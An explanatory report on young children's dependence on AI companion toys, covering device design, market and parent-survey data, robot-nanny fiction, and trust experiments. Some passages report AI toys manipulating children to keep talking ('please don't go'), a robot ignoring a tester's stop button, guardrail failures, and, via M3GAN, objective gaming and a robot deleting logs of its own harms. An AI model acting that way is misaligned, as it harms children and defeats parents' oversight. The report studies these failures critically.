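# Children's dependence on AI companion devices that instruct and guard them

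## What are AI companion devices, and which of them tell children what to do?

AI companion devices are children's toys, robots and other gadgets that hold open-ended conversations through an AI model and that their makers present as friends, helpers or carers. Most look like ordinary toys. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), from Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families on media, reports tests of three: a plush alien called Grem, a stuffed dinosaur called Bondu and a small robot called Miko 3. Chinese shops also carry building-block robots that teach a little coding and voice devices that make up stories on request, according to Xinhua's *AI breathes more emotional value into time-honored toy industry* (2026). One Shenzhen company, Haivivi, puts its electronics inside figures of the superhero Ultraman, which then talk like him.

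Mattel's Hello Barbie, an earlier talking toy, recognised children's speech but picked its answers from more than 8,000 recorded lines (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, *If My Toy Could Talk*, 2026). Newer devices run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. These models compose a new reply each time, so a child may hear sentences that nobody has read beforehand. According to Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues in *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), these toys share open-ended spoken dialogue, memory of earlier conversations, and replies tailored to the particular child.

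A command is anything the device says that directs the child to do or not do something, from "brush your teeth" to "stay in your room". A parent could in principle have read every command Hello Barbie would ever give, but there is no complete list of Grem's commands to read.

### One exchange, from the microphone to the parent's app

Suppose a six-year-old in pyjamas tells a plush dinosaur, "I don't want to go to bed."

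Devices differ in when their microphones are on. Some listen all the time for a wake word, a set phrase that activates the device. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back* reports that the consumer group PIRG tested four devices and found one that kept recording for ten seconds after the user stopped speaking and another that recorded constantly. *The New Wild West of AI Kids’ Toys* describes Gabbo, a toy from Grem's maker Curio, whose microphone picks up nothing while the toy is speaking, so it misses what a child says when interrupting.

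Speech recognition software then turns the sound into text. The software has trouble with small children's speech, and the model answers the text it gets, including any mistakes. When a three-year-old told Gabbo "I'm sad", the toy misheard and called itself "a happy little bot", according to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*.

Next the software assembles the text the model will read, and the child's sentence is a small part of it. The software puts hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before that sentence to set the persona (a name, a character, a way of talking) and the rules. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (Gupta and Hsu, 2026) describes the other inputs for a research prototype that is not on sale. Its model also receives a profile of the child with name, age, gender and a short personality summary,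 then the last few turns of conversation, then any stored memories that seem relevant. To find those memories, the program converts each remembered sentence into a list of numbers, measures how similar it is to the list for what the child has just said, and drops everything below a fixed threshold. If the child mentions bed, the program might retrieve a note that this child is afraid of the dark.

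The toy's persona, its rules and all the information about the child that it uses must fit in a short text if the toy is to answer promptly. Gupta and Hsu wanted theirs to work without the internet, on a small computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. To reply within about two seconds, it had room for roughly 1,000 tokens, or pieces of words, of such text. People answer one another in about a quarter of a second. The toys that Common Sense Media tested all connect to the internet, so their makers can use much larger models running elsewhere.

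The model then generates a reply. Around this point, guardrails apply, which are rules, filters or training steps meant to keep the output suitable for a child. Makers typically add them to a model that learned from adult internet text, as Common Sense Media notes. These guardrails can fail. In PIRG's tests of seven toys in November 2026, two gave sexually explicit answers and became less reliable the longer the conversation ran, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The toy speaks whatever passes the guardrails in a synthetic voice.

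Storage comes later. Once the child has been silent for a while, Gupta and Hsu's program goes back over the conversation, extracts what seems worth keeping and merges it with older memories. It also forgets, by a formula:

R = e^(−t/S)

Here R is how well the program retains a memory, t is the number of days since it last used that memory, and S is the memory's strength, which starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each use. After three days, R is about 0.05 for a memory the program has never used and about 0.74 for one it has used nine times. The program deletes memories whose R falls below a cut-off, so it keeps the subjects a child often returns to for longer. Gupta and Hsu did not simulate the passage of time in their tests, so how this would work over months with a real child is unknown.

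Many devices also have a parent's app with time limits, content filters and a conversation history. Grem and Bondu give parents written transcripts, but Miko 3 does not.

### Where a command comes from

Say the dinosaur answers, "Teeth first, then bed!" Whose command is that?

When an AI toy tells a child to go to bed, the rule may come from the maker. One line about healthy bedtime habits in the toy's hidden instructions would be enough, and it would reach every child who owns the toy. The rule may come from a parent, if the app accepts house rules or a bedtime. Or nobody may have set it, and the model is following the way conversations tend to go in the many bedtime scenes it learned from. The child hears the same thing in each case, and a parent who reads the transcript afterwards would usually have no way to tell where the rule came from.

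Writing a persona takes little work. PIRG's staff signed up as developers with five AI companies and built a simulated teddy-bear chatbot on three of the platforms in under 15 minutes each, Futurism reported. Only Anthropic asked whether the planned product was for minors.

But the person who writes a device's persona does not fully control what it says. Xiao and colleagues let 76 children aged seven to nine set up talking versions of their own toys. The children answered questions such as "What is your toy's job or special purpose?", set rules for its behaviour, and could adjust its assertiveness. The model still added traits that no child had asked for, or failed to keep to the ones they had chosen. When that happened, the children mostly corrected the toy in conversation or tried again. Few changed the settings, which they would have had to do to make a correction last.

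A toy's guardrails can also produce commands. When a five-year-old told Gabbo "I love you", the toy replied with a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided", as Spichak recounts in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (2026). The reply reads like safety text that slipped out in place of an answer, but it is still an instruction to the child, and presumably one that no parent would have chosen.

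Other commands serve mainly to keep the child talking. The US senator Marsha Blackburn brought a Miko robot to a hearing and objected to its telling children "please don't go!" and "take me with you", as Klein reported in *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). Such pleas also direct a child's behaviour, but they are easier to miss than an order like "brush your teeth".

### Playmate, teacher, routine-setter, guard

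How much a device directs a child depends on the job it is doing, and many products do several at once.

Gabbo is an AI companion device for play. Researchers at Cambridge watched 14 children aged three to five play with it. Commands during play tend to be part of a game ("now you hide"), and a child can ignore them with little consequence.

Luka, a robot designed as a reading companion, does a teacher's job, which involves giving instructions, such as telling a child to turn the page or try a word again. The Cambridge team found just seven earlier studies on AI toys and early development, all from 2019 to 2022, and Luka was the only toy in them that a parent could buy. These studies came before today's language models had spread into toys.

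A routine-setter's main purpose is to tell a child when to do things such as get up, wash, pack a bag and turn out the lights. The most familiar product that can do this is Amazon's Echo Dot Kids, a children's version of a smart speaker. Amazon's Alexa software lets an adult schedule a reminder that the speaker reads aloud at a set time. The command then clearly comes from the adult, whereas it is less clear who is behind the dinosaur's commands. The Echo is only marginally a companion device, because Amazon sells it more as an assistant than as a friend.

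Guarding means watching over a child and acting to keep the child safe by warning, directing, restricting or alerting an adult. Bondu comes closest to this among the companion devices that Common Sense Media tested. When a tester posing as an eight-year-old made several statements about self-harm, Bondu responded appropriately and flagged the conversation for the parent. In the next exchange, it gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals but did not flag the conversation. Notifications that the makers described as "real-time" arrived after long delays.

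AI companion devices on sale in 2026 do little to guard children. A parent can buy one that sends alerts about some of the things a child says, and one that includes cautions such as "ask a grown-up" in its answers. Time limits and content filters are common, but they restrict the device more than the child. Camera monitors and location watches, which are separate products, can alert an adult that a child has moved or left an area, but they generally don't hold conversations.

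The robot nanny of fiction, by contrast, sees that a child is about to come to harm, decides by itself what to do, and makes it happen, either by giving an order the child has to obey or by barring the door. No test has shown a companion device on sale doing this. Spichak quotes the bioethicist Łukasz Kamieński, who points out that these toys already have microphones and cameras and that some have facial recognition. But to guard a child, a machine would also have to tell a climbing game from a fall about to happen, which takes much more than a camera.

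### How many there are, and what parents want from them

Nobody has a firm figure for the market. Spichak gives an estimate of 22 million AI toys sold worldwide in 2025, 10 million of them educational. Curio's *What Do Kids Actually Prefer?*, a post on the toy maker's blog, reports estimates of their value for the same year from about $2 billion to $40 billion, depending on what each research firm counts. For 22 million toys, the high estimate works out at more than $1,800 each, so it must include much more than talking toys. The low estimate gives about $90 each, which is much closer to the price of a talking plush toy, such as the $120 stuffed panda in PIRG's 2026 tests. Curio calls AI toys "still niche", although it would benefit from making the market look large.

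China is the centre of the trade. Sales there came to 29 billion yuan (a little over $4 billion) in 2025 and should reach 34.2 billion yuan in 2026, according to industry ministry data in *消息称“AI玩具”赛道火热* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Xinhua cites a forecast of 85 billion yuan by 2030. The IT之家 article also describes cooling investment, very similar products and a problem with returns.

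The best evidence on families comes from *AI in the Toy Box* (Robb and Mann, 2026), a survey that Common Sense Media published in January 2026. In the first week of December 2025, 1,004 American parents of children aged up to eight answered it online. The sample is nationally representative, with a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points. The questionnaire gave parents a definition that included toys, robots and stuffed animals made for children but excluded general assistants such as Alexa and Siri.

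Almost half of the parents (49%) had bought such a toy or were considering it. According to Klein, this included 15% who had already bought one and 10% who definitely planned to. Ownership was higher among parents of five- to eight-year-olds (19%) than among parents of younger children (12%). Interest was strongest in families with incomes under $50,000, where 65% planned to buy one or were thinking about it, compared with 39% of families earning $100,000 or more.

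Asked what they wanted from the toys, parents put friendship last:

| What the toy might do | Parents who called it extremely or very important |
|---|---|
| Help the child learn | 70% |
| Encourage good behaviour or manners | 62% |
| Give practice in conversation or social skills | 51% |
| Join in imaginative play | 40% |
| Monitor the child while the parent is out of the room | 37% |
| Give the child something to do alone | 35% |
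| Provide companionship | 22% |

On a separate question, 56% said they did not want the toy to be a companion to their child. Makers sell these devices as friends, but many parents seem to prefer a tutor that can also correct table manners, and more than a third want something that keeps watch. Demand for devices that instruct and guard children exceeds supply.

Parents worried most about the collection of personal information, with 83% at least moderately concerned, followed by hacking (80%) and the difficulty of setting limits on use (79%). About three in four worried that the toy might say something inappropriate, untrue or unsafe, and 64% that it would cut into time with family and friends. Robb and Mann report that among the 348 parents whose children already used such toys, only 4% knew of the toy having said something inappropriate, untrue or unsafe, but a third were not sure. Those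 who were unsure may also not know what the toy has told their child to do.

In 2026 BSI, Britain's national standards body, surveyed 1,000 parents of children up to 16. Half said their child had been given an AI toy or device. This figure isn't comparable to the American 15%, because BSI's definition includes tablets and its survey covered much older children. Of the parents surveyed, 54% said they were likely to let their child play with an AI toy unsupervised.

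### Trust, reliance and the power to object

Parents and researchers use several terms for what can go right or wrong between a child and an AI companion device, but people don't clearly distinguish these terms in everyday speech.

Trust calibration is how closely a child's trust in a device matches the device's reliability on the matter at hand. A girl is well calibrated if she believes her toy about the noise a lion makes but asks her father before eating a berry the toy has called safe. Trusting a device less does not necessarily improve calibration. A child who ignores a toy's correct warning that a pan is hot is badly calibrated.

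Over-reliance is following or using a device when the child's own judgement or a person's help would have served better. For example, a boy might see the rain through the window and still ask the robot whether he needs a coat. Doing this once is harmless, but it becomes a concern if he stops checking the weather himself.

A child is emotionally dependent on a device if they need it for comfort or company, to the point that they are distressed without it or turn to it instead of people. A child who cannot sleep because she left her AI dinosaur at a friend's house, and who turns down her mother's offer to sit with her, shows both signs. Many children are just as upset when they lose an ordinary teddy bear, so it is hard in practice to tell dependence from ordinary attachment.

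Supervising a device means noticing what it is doing, judging whether that is right, and stopping or correcting it when it is wrong. For example, if a robot's clock is wrong and it announces bedtime at four in the afternoon, a child might see the daylight, say it can't be bedtime, and switch the robot off. To do this, the child needs to pay attention, know something about the world, and have an off switch that works.

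A child contests a command when they refuse or question it and the device or an adult takes the objection into account. A child who tells a robot "Mum said I could stay up for the film" has contested its command if the robot gives way or Mum overrules it. If the robot repeats itself and no adult hears, the child has only complained. In one of Common Sense Media's tests, Miko 3 started playing an unwanted nursery rhyme. The tester pressed the stop button twice, and each time the robot suggested checking with a grown-up and kept playing the song.

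A child can also comply, that is, do as the device says, without believing that it is right. Adults do this with satnavs.

### From three to nine

All of this looks different at three and at nine. The ages that follow are averages, and children vary widely around them.

Children get better with age at telling living things from nonliving ones. Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist, reported in the 1920s that young children call the sun or a bicycle alive because it moves. Later researchers asked simpler questions and found that most children of three or four can say that a puppy will grow and a doll won't, though children go on making mistakes about plants for several years. A talking toy is hard to classify because it answers and remembers the child's name, yet never eats or grows. Common Sense Media states that children of five and under "cannot reliably distinguish AI from real people".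 That may well be true of a doll that talks back, though it would be too strong a claim about dolls in general. The children of six to eleven whom Dangol and colleagues observed still treated the toys as social beings, while testing them hard to find out what they could do.

Young children are also still learning to understand other minds. In a test that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, a boy puts his chocolate in one cupboard, and his mother moves it while he is out. Asked where he will look for it, most three-year-olds point to where the chocolate is now, while most five-year-olds point to where he left it, because they understand that a person can believe something false. A child who doesn't yet understand this will probably find it hard to think that a confident, friendly voice is mistaken. The ability to reason about what one person thinks another person thinks develops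 later, often around six to eight, and a child needs something like it to suspect that a company built the toy to make her want to keep talking.

Control over impulses grows more slowly, through the whole period and well past it. Philip Zelazo and other psychologists have children sort picture cards by colour, then ask them to switch to shape. Many three-year-olds can state the new rule but keep sorting by colour. By age five, most can switch. So a very young child may know that she must not open the front door, yet still open it when a cheerful voice suggests a game outside.

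## What do stories about robot carers claim, and can fiction count as evidence?

Isaac Asimov began writing "Robbie", an early story about a robot nursemaid, in June 1939, when nobody could have built one, and a science fiction magazine published it the next year. Robbie looks after a small girl called Gloria Weston and was designed only for that work. "He just can't help being faithful and loving and kind," her father says. The 1940 version does not include Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being (he added a mention of it later), so the family relies on the manufacturer's design and the father's faith in it.

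Robbie can't talk, so he gives Gloria no spoken commands, and she gives most of the orders in their games. But she has no say in whether she keeps him. Her mother fears that he might malfunction and dislikes Gloria's preferring him to other children, and she wears her husband down until he returns Robbie to the factory. The parents tell Gloria that he walked away and get her a collie, but she is miserable. Her father arranges a visit to the factory where Robbie now works, Gloria runs in front of a moving vehicle to reach him, and he rescues her. Her mother then gives in. The rescue addresses the mother's worry about safety, but Asimov never resolves her worry about other children, since Gloria's best friend is still a robot.

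In Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age* (1995), a rich man's children lack the traits that made him successful. As Stephenson explains in *Emerson, AI, and The Force*, the man suspects that they never had to work hard or overcome obstacles, and he expects his granddaughter to turn out the same way. He can't take over her upbringing, but her parents could hardly object to an educational present. He therefore commissions an engineer to make the Young Lady's Illustrated Primer, a machine in the form of a book that adapts to its reader as she grows.

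A stolen copy of the Primer, which no parent chose for her, reaches Nell, a poor and neglected girl of about four. It teaches her mainly through a long fairy tale about a Princess Nell, who has to work out what to do next, and Nell can question the book or shut it. The Primer serves her very well, and she grows up to be powerful. But an actress whom Nell has never met reads many of its lines to her from far away, and comes to love her. In 2012 someone who hoped to build a real Primer asked Stephenson what to get right. He replied, "Kids need to get answers from humans who love them" (quoted in Willison, 2024, *A tip from Neal Stephenson*). Stephenson doesn't seem to think the machine would be enough.

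Ted Chiang's "Dacey's Patent Automatic Nanny" (2011) comes close to the opposite case, in which a child has a machine and hardly anyone else. SuperSummary's study guide to *Exhalation*, the collection that includes the story, describes the plot in detail. Reginald Dacey, a Victorian mathematician, learns that his son's nanny is cruel and designs a mechanical one to raise rational children. Parents buy 150 of them in six months. Then one of the machines throws a child and kills him, after the child's parents have tampered with its springs, and the public no longer wants them.

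Dacey's son Lionel later tries to prove his father right by having a machine raise a boy, Edmund. By age two, Edmund doesn't respond to Lionel, who leaves him in an institution. At five he has almost stopped growing, but he starts to gain height and weight after a doctor gives him an automatic nanny. When he is 13, the staff teach him using mechanical arms and a device that makes their voices sound robotic, and they discover that he was never as slow as they had thought. The nanny did what its inventor wanted, reliably and without cruelty, but Edmund was an infant who couldn't refuse it, and he learned to respond only to machines. SuperSummary reads the story as an allegory of children and screens, but unlike Edmund, most children with a tablet also have people around them all day.

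In Malka Older's *Actually Naneen* (2019), republished by the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, robot nannies are ordinary household goods. Three mothers on a park bench compare models, and one of them, Shristi, is thinking of replacing Naneen, who also raised her. Most nannies give the children their full attention by default, but parents can set override words or conditions that redirect that attention to the adults. Shristi is tired of her friends, so she secretly taps her watch, and Naneen gives the children a five-minute warning. The children think the warning is part of Naneen's routine and don't know that their mother wants to get away. When her elder daughter asks on the way home why they have to leave early, Shristi says it is to get dinner ready.

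One of the girls does win an argument. When Shristi gives her too many carrot sticks, she protests that she only wants one, and her exasperated mother puts the extras back. Her protest works because a parent is there. *What Role Should Technology Play in Childhood?* (2019), a Slate essay responding to the story, points out that Mary Poppins could disagree with the parents or the children and could quit, and asks whether a robot could. Naneen just wears out, getting the girls' names wrong and sometimes needing an instruction twice. She also sends them to ask their mother about cookies, although Shristi has set her to judge their food by herself. Shristi's friends take this as proof that Naneen needs replacing, though many real parents might consider it her best feature.

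The robot in the film *M3GAN* (2022) has the plainest instruction of the five. Gemma, a toy designer, takes in her orphaned niece, Cady, and leaves much of the parenting to a prototype robot doll. She pairs the robot with Cady as its primary user, and its directive is to protect Cady from all physical and mental harm, according to Cinapse's *Creepy killer robots can add a new name to the horror genre*. Cady comes to depend on it completely. The robot kills a neighbour's dog and later kills people. Saying no to it has little effect, even when Gemma does. Cady helps stop it by using a control glove to send a second, bigger robot to fight it.

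### "Happy and safe" as an instruction

Murphy and deWitte (2023) argue in the *Science Robotics* article *M3GAN: The real horror is the lack of ethics in robotics* that if a robot went from protecting a child to murder, the fault would lie with the field that builds such machines. Murphy, a roboticist, explains the technical side in a companion post, *M3GAN* (2023), on the site Robotics Through Science Fiction. Murphy writes that such a change could really happen, in the sense that real robots do learn to do things nobody intended.

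Murphy argues that the trickiest part of machine learning is specifying what the machine should learn. Engineers do this with an objective function, a formula that scores each result, and the machine adjusts itself to score higher. Murphy compares this to fairy tales in which a wish comes true exactly as worded. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2018 paper Murphy cites, collects real cases. In one, researchers rewarded simulated creatures for moving fast, and tall creatures evolved that picked up speed by falling over.

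In a very simplified form, M3GAN's goal might look like this:

score = H + S

H is how happy the child seems and S is how safe she is. In the film, the neighbour's dog bites Cady. Suppose mending the fence would raise S by 5 points and killing the dog would raise it by 6. A robot that follows the formula kills the dog, because that raises S more and the formula gives no weight to the dog's life.

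An engineer should add a large penalty for harming anyone, but the two original terms would still cause problems. A robot can't observe happiness directly. M3GAN infers Cady's emotions from biometrics, such as signs in her face and body, so anything that produces the right signs will raise H. If a hug from the robot calms Cady faster than waiting for her aunt does, every hug adds points, and nothing subtracts points when she stops looking for her aunt. What Murphy calls Cady's "obsessive dependence" on M3GAN would count as success. Happiness and safety can also conflict. A girl who never climbs a tree does well on S but misses the fun of climbing, so somebody has to decide how much risk that fun is worth.

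Murphy thinks the film gets some of the engineering wrong. A real robot would probably have to learn several things at once, including the layout of the house and the family's routines. M3GAN also writes itself readable lines of code, one of which amounts to deleting the logs for any day on which it has killed someone. Real learning changes an enormous number of numerical weights, so a worried parent who inspected the robot would not find a readable instruction like that.

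A more basic difference from M3GAN is that AI toys on sale in 2026 mostly run on ready-made language models with written instructions, and don't learn how to raise a score while living with a child. But a written instruction to "keep the child happy and safe" is as incomplete as a numerical score for the same goal. It doesn't specify whether the child should be happy tonight or next year, or whether happiness or safety takes priority when the child wants to do something slightly risky. The model has to fill these gaps from what it learned in training.

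### What a made-up case can show

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, criticizes arguments that start from films. He complains that more than half the time, people who hear about advanced AI bring up the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He objects partly to the sampling. Cases used as evidence should resemble the world, but authors invent theirs and keep the ones that make a good story.

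The five stories above illustrate his point. Chiang made up both the one death and the 150 early sales, so they can't be used to estimate an accident rate. All five plots also depend on something going wrong. A story in which a robot reminds a boy to brush his teeth, and he does, would be hard to sell, although most evenings with such a device may go that way.

Yudkowsky also objects that a story can't represent probabilities. A forecaster can estimate a 1% chance that a robot will injure a child this year, but in a story the robot either injures one or doesn't. Each extra detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true as told.

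Researchers who write scenarios about new technology reply that they aren't predicting anything. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, reviewed 59 papers from the past ten years that used scenarios to explore the future of some emerging technology. They sorted the papers by main purpose:

| Purpose of the scenarios | Papers |
|---|---|
| Find out what the people affected need and value | 22 |
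| Help marginalised groups to imagine technologies of their own | 12 |
| Prompt ethical reflection | 10 |
| Anticipate threats and risks | 10 |
| Explore how people see a new kind of device | 5 |

One paper on threats looked at what might go wrong when children use internet-connected devices. A scenario can be useful without coming true.

That is a fair defence, but the review can't show how well the method works, because Barnett and colleagues relied on the aims researchers stated and did not check whether the threats those researchers imagined later appeared. They also concede much of Yudkowsky's complaint by quoting a warning from earlier scenario research that scenarios are "always selective and political". In *M3GAN 2.0*, Williams, Kearns and Owens make a different case for the films, arguing that they get a large audience talking about AI policy. The films probably do, but they can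 also get people talking about killer dolls when a toy that gives bad advice is the more likely problem.

A story can suggest what to look for, but it can't show how often it happens. Asimov's account of Gloria's grief is a good reason to study how real children react when they lose a device, but it isn't evidence that they will grieve as she does.

Fiction can also yield data if the researcher lets other people complete it. Liao and Muller (2019), in *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, wrote a short story called "The Nanny Bot" with a gap in the middle for participants to fill. Two parents are going back to full-time work and need someone to look after their baby, Ariel, for an extra hour or two at the end of the day. They visit an online Bot Store, copy their close friends' specifications, and start changing the robot's personality, skin colour and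 gender. The gap comes at this point. When the story resumes, the parents accept their friends' settings for everything else and look forward to the robot's arrival.

Six volunteers took part individually in interviews and writing tasks. A group at a 2017 workshop instead drew up the shop's list of features. The interviews brought out people's reasons better, while the writers went further into what happened to the family afterwards. Participants wanted the robot to be punctual and to "never have accidents". They also cared about keeping up the family's language and habits and encouraging the child to interact with others. They disagreed widely over privacy and how much the robot should decide for itself.

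Liao and Muller had too few participants to find out how many people hold these values, only that somebody does. The story is also leading, because the parents are already in the shop when it breaks off and are pleased with their purchase when it resumes. Participants do sometimes resist a story's framing. In another unfinished story, an orchard owner had to choose between robots and migrant workers, and people suggested using both. Liao and Muller's list of values from the nanny story doesn't include the child's being able to say no, perhaps because the child, Ariel, is a baby.

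Stories also influence what engineers build. *Reading Robots* (DeFalco, 2025) notes that robot designers often name *Star Wars*, Asimov's novels and Pixar films as inspirations. The Primer has similarly influenced people who make educational software. *Kids need to get answers from humans who love them* (2024), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, quotes the designer Andy Matuschak as saying that most technologists interested in learning, if asked what they dream of achieving, will say "building the Primer". This influence makes it risky to credit authors with foresight. If a company sets out to build the Primer and succeeds, Stephenson's novel will look like a good prediction, even though the company used it more as a specification.

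### A bear, a chirp and a closed door

In this invented example, a five-year-old girl is alone in her bedroom while her father is downstairs with the washing machine running. The smoke alarm on the landing has a low battery, so it chirps about once a minute. In a fire it would sound loudly, over and over. She asks her toy bear, "What's that beeping?" The bear answers, "That's the smoke alarm! Stay here and shut the door." She shuts the door and sits down on her bed.

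The bear could give this command without anyone having meant harm. Its model reads only text, so it may have received her question but not the sound of the chirp. A small child's question about beeping could easily lead it to fire safety advice, which includes shutting the door if you cannot get out. People who can get out should leave, so in a real fire the command might kill her. If the chirp only means a low battery, the command keeps a puzzled child in her room when she could have gone to ask her father. She can't easily tell which situation she is in.

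It is tempting to look at the girl on the bed and conclude that the bear controls her. That conclusion runs together at least five claims, which need separate tests:

| Claim | What would support it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| She believes the bear. | When her father asks, she says it is dangerous outside her room. | She is repeating the bear's words without having a view. |
| She obeys it. | She was on her way to the landing, and she turned back. | She wanted to stay in her room anyway. |
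| She is attached to it. | She misses the bear when it is away, and wants it, not her father, when she is frightened. | She likes it as she likes any favourite toy. |
| She has stopped judging alone. | Before she had the bear, she would have gone to see what the noise was. | Children of five without such a toy also stay put. |
| She cannot contest it. | She says "Daddy told me to go outside if it beeps", the bear repeats itself, and no adult hears. | She could have called her father and didn't think of it. |

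Any one of these can be true without the others. She might think the bear is being silly and shut the door anyway, because that's the sort of thing they do in games. Or she might believe every word and run downstairs in a fright. The claim about her judgement is probably the hardest to test, because it concerns a change over months. Her behaviour on one evening would have to be compared with her own earlier behaviour or with that of similar children who never had a bear.

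The full robot-nanny story needs all five claims to be true. If each had a 70% chance (an invented figure) and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. They surely aren't independent, because a child who loves the bear is probably more ready to believe it, and that would raise the figure. Still, it can never be higher than the chance of the least likely claim.

The girl could come to harm even if much of the story doesn't hold. If the bear gives her a wrong command and she obeys it, she ends up in the wrong place whether or not she believes the bear or loves it. Her belief and love matter more for choosing a remedy. Teaching her to doubt what the bear says won't help much if she obeys without believing it, and an off switch is little use if she sees the bear as a friend and can't bring herself to turn it off.

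## When does a young child believe what a device says?

It is unclear whether the girl who shut her bedroom door believed her bear. Psychologists have a standard method for measuring selective trust, a child's tendency to believe some speakers more than others, such as those who have been right before. They designed it to compare people and later adapted it to robots and voice assistants.

### How the experiment works

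Baumann, Goldman and colleagues (2023) ran a typical version of this experiment with Canadian children aged three and five in *People Do Not Always Know Best*. On a video call, each child saw a young woman and a small humanoid robot called Nao sitting side by side, with everyday objects between them. Nao named every object correctly. The woman called a car a book, a ball a shoe and a cup a dog, according to The Sector's *Do preschoolers prefer to learn from competent robots, or incompetent humans?* Children of this age know what a car is, so they could tell which of the two was reliable.

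The children then saw objects they had no word for, such as the top of a turkey baster and a silicone muffin container. For each object, the robot and the woman gave different invented names, such as "mido" and "dax", and the experimenter asked the child what it was called. The child couldn't work out the answer, so she had to side with one speaker. If she was only guessing, she would choose the robot's name about half the time.

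*Retrospective inferences in selective trust* summarises research in which children from about four onwards usually believe whichever of two people was right earlier. The choice is harder between an accurate robot and an inaccurate human, because the unreliable speaker is the one of the child's own kind.

The five-year-olds believed the robot, Nao, significantly more often than the woman, but the three-year-olds believed each about equally often. Baumann and colleagues repeated the test with new children and a truck-shaped robot called Cozmo, and found the same pattern. They also asked what robots have inside them. The five-year-olds chose machinery over biological organs, so mistaking Nao for a person does not explain why they believed it. The three-year-olds chose organs and machinery equally often.

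The three-year-olds' even split could mean that they were torn between the accurate speaker and the human one, or that they were guessing. Two other studies suggest that they were torn. Brink and Wellman (2018), in *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots*, tested 102 three-year-olds with pairs of machines and no human. The two robots differed physically only in colour, according to the British Psychological Society (BPS), and the children trusted the accurate one more. So three-year-olds can keep track of a robot's accuracy when they don't have to side against a person.

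The other study, *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026), used informants that gestured without speaking, including robots that gave few signs of acting on their own. Three-year-olds noticed who was accurate but hesitated to side with a competent robot over an incompetent human. Five-year-olds sided with the accurate informant, even though these robots seemed much less alive than Nao.

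### Do young children prefer people or robots?

A child alone with a talking toy usually has no second speaker to compare it with. Li and Yow (2024) came closer to that situation in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant...* by showing each child either a robot or a human adult, never both. They tested 120 Singaporean children aged three to five. The informant named familiar objects, either all correctly or all incorrectly, and then named new ones. Across this age range, children trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate human. The older children also distrusted an inaccurate robot and an inaccurate human about equally, but the younger ones trusted the inaccurate human more than the inaccurate robot.

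Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025) found something similar in *Living in a digital ecology*, which also tested a voice assistant, a device without a humanlike face or body. They assigned 180 Chinese preschoolers, just over four years old on average, to an accurate or inaccurate voice assistant, robot or human. Whether the children believed a machine depended on how accurate it had been. But they generally trusted the humans, even those who had just got everything wrong.

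These two studies suggest that small children are stricter with machines than with people. Stower, Kappas and Sommer found the opposite tendency in a 2024 study in *Computers in Human Behavior*. They showed 111 children aged three to six videos of a robot and a human in which both were reliable, only the human was, or only the robot was. The children mostly followed whichever speaker had been right, but when both had been right, they favoured the robot. Dolan (2024), in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, adds that the youngest children favoured the robot most and that the preference for the human grew with age.

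Part of this conflict comes from how the studies were designed. The human in Baumann's experiments was always wrong, so a five-year-old who cared about accuracy had to choose the robot. In the study by Stower, Kappas and Sommer, older children favoured the human most when the human was reliable, which also fits a growing concern for accuracy. The youngest children's behaviour is harder to reconcile. They may find a robot on a screen more exciting than an adult when nothing else separates the two, and still find it hard to reject what an adult tells them face to face, but this is a guess. Another abstract, *Children's Trust in Technological and Human Informants*, reports that four-year-olds preferred to ask a human and that five-year-olds increasingly preferred the technology, the reverse of the age trend Dolan describes.

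Stower, Kappas and Sommer also asked children whether they would prefer the robot or the human as a friend, a teacher or someone to tell a secret to. The children favoured the robot much more strongly in these answers than in the naming task. They also tended to say that an unreliable human, but not an unreliable robot, was doing things on purpose. A child may therefore believe a toy somewhat less after it makes mistakes but still be fond of it.

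Researchers disagree about why some children trust machines more than others. In Brink and Wellman's study, three-year-olds trusted the accurate robot more if they thought it had a mind of its own. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) found no such link among four- to seven-year-olds, who instead trusted the robot more if they believed it knew the answers to a lot of questions. If that is right, a plush dinosaur that answers every question may get little of its credibility from its appearance.

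### How much weight the robot studies can bear

Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2021) screened 414 papers for *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots* and pooled 20 studies that had usable numbers. The children were aged 3 to 17, with an average age of about eight. The meta-analysis separated competency trust (whether a child believes the robot is right) from social trust (whether the child would tell it a secret). Most of the studies compared a more human-like robot, or a human, with something more machine-like. Neither kind of trust showed a significant overall effect when analysed separately.

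Most of the studies were too small to detect an effect. The average effect on competency trust was slight, at 0.16 standard deviations. A typical study comparing separate groups had 40 children, which gave it about an 11% chance of detecting an effect of that size. An 80% chance would require 558 children in each group. Small studies also produce chance results. One analysis suggested that children trusted a robot more after it made a mistake, but the result rested on three measurements and was no longer significant when the team analysed both kinds of trust together.

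The meta-analysis left out studies in which children only watched videos. That rule would have excluded several of the best-known later experiments, including the one that Stower, Kappas and Sommer ran themselves. Video lets researchers test more children and show them all exactly the same robot, but a clip can't respond to the child. In one study with live partners, *Shall I Trust You?* (2020), Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues had preschool and school-age children play with either a human or a humanoid robot that gained, lost and then regained their trust. They found no substantial difference in trust between the two.

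The best-supported finding is that by about age five, children believe a machine that has been right over a person who has been wrong, and that they trust a machine less after it makes obvious mistakes. Researchers don't yet know whether three-year-olds tend to trust people or machines more.

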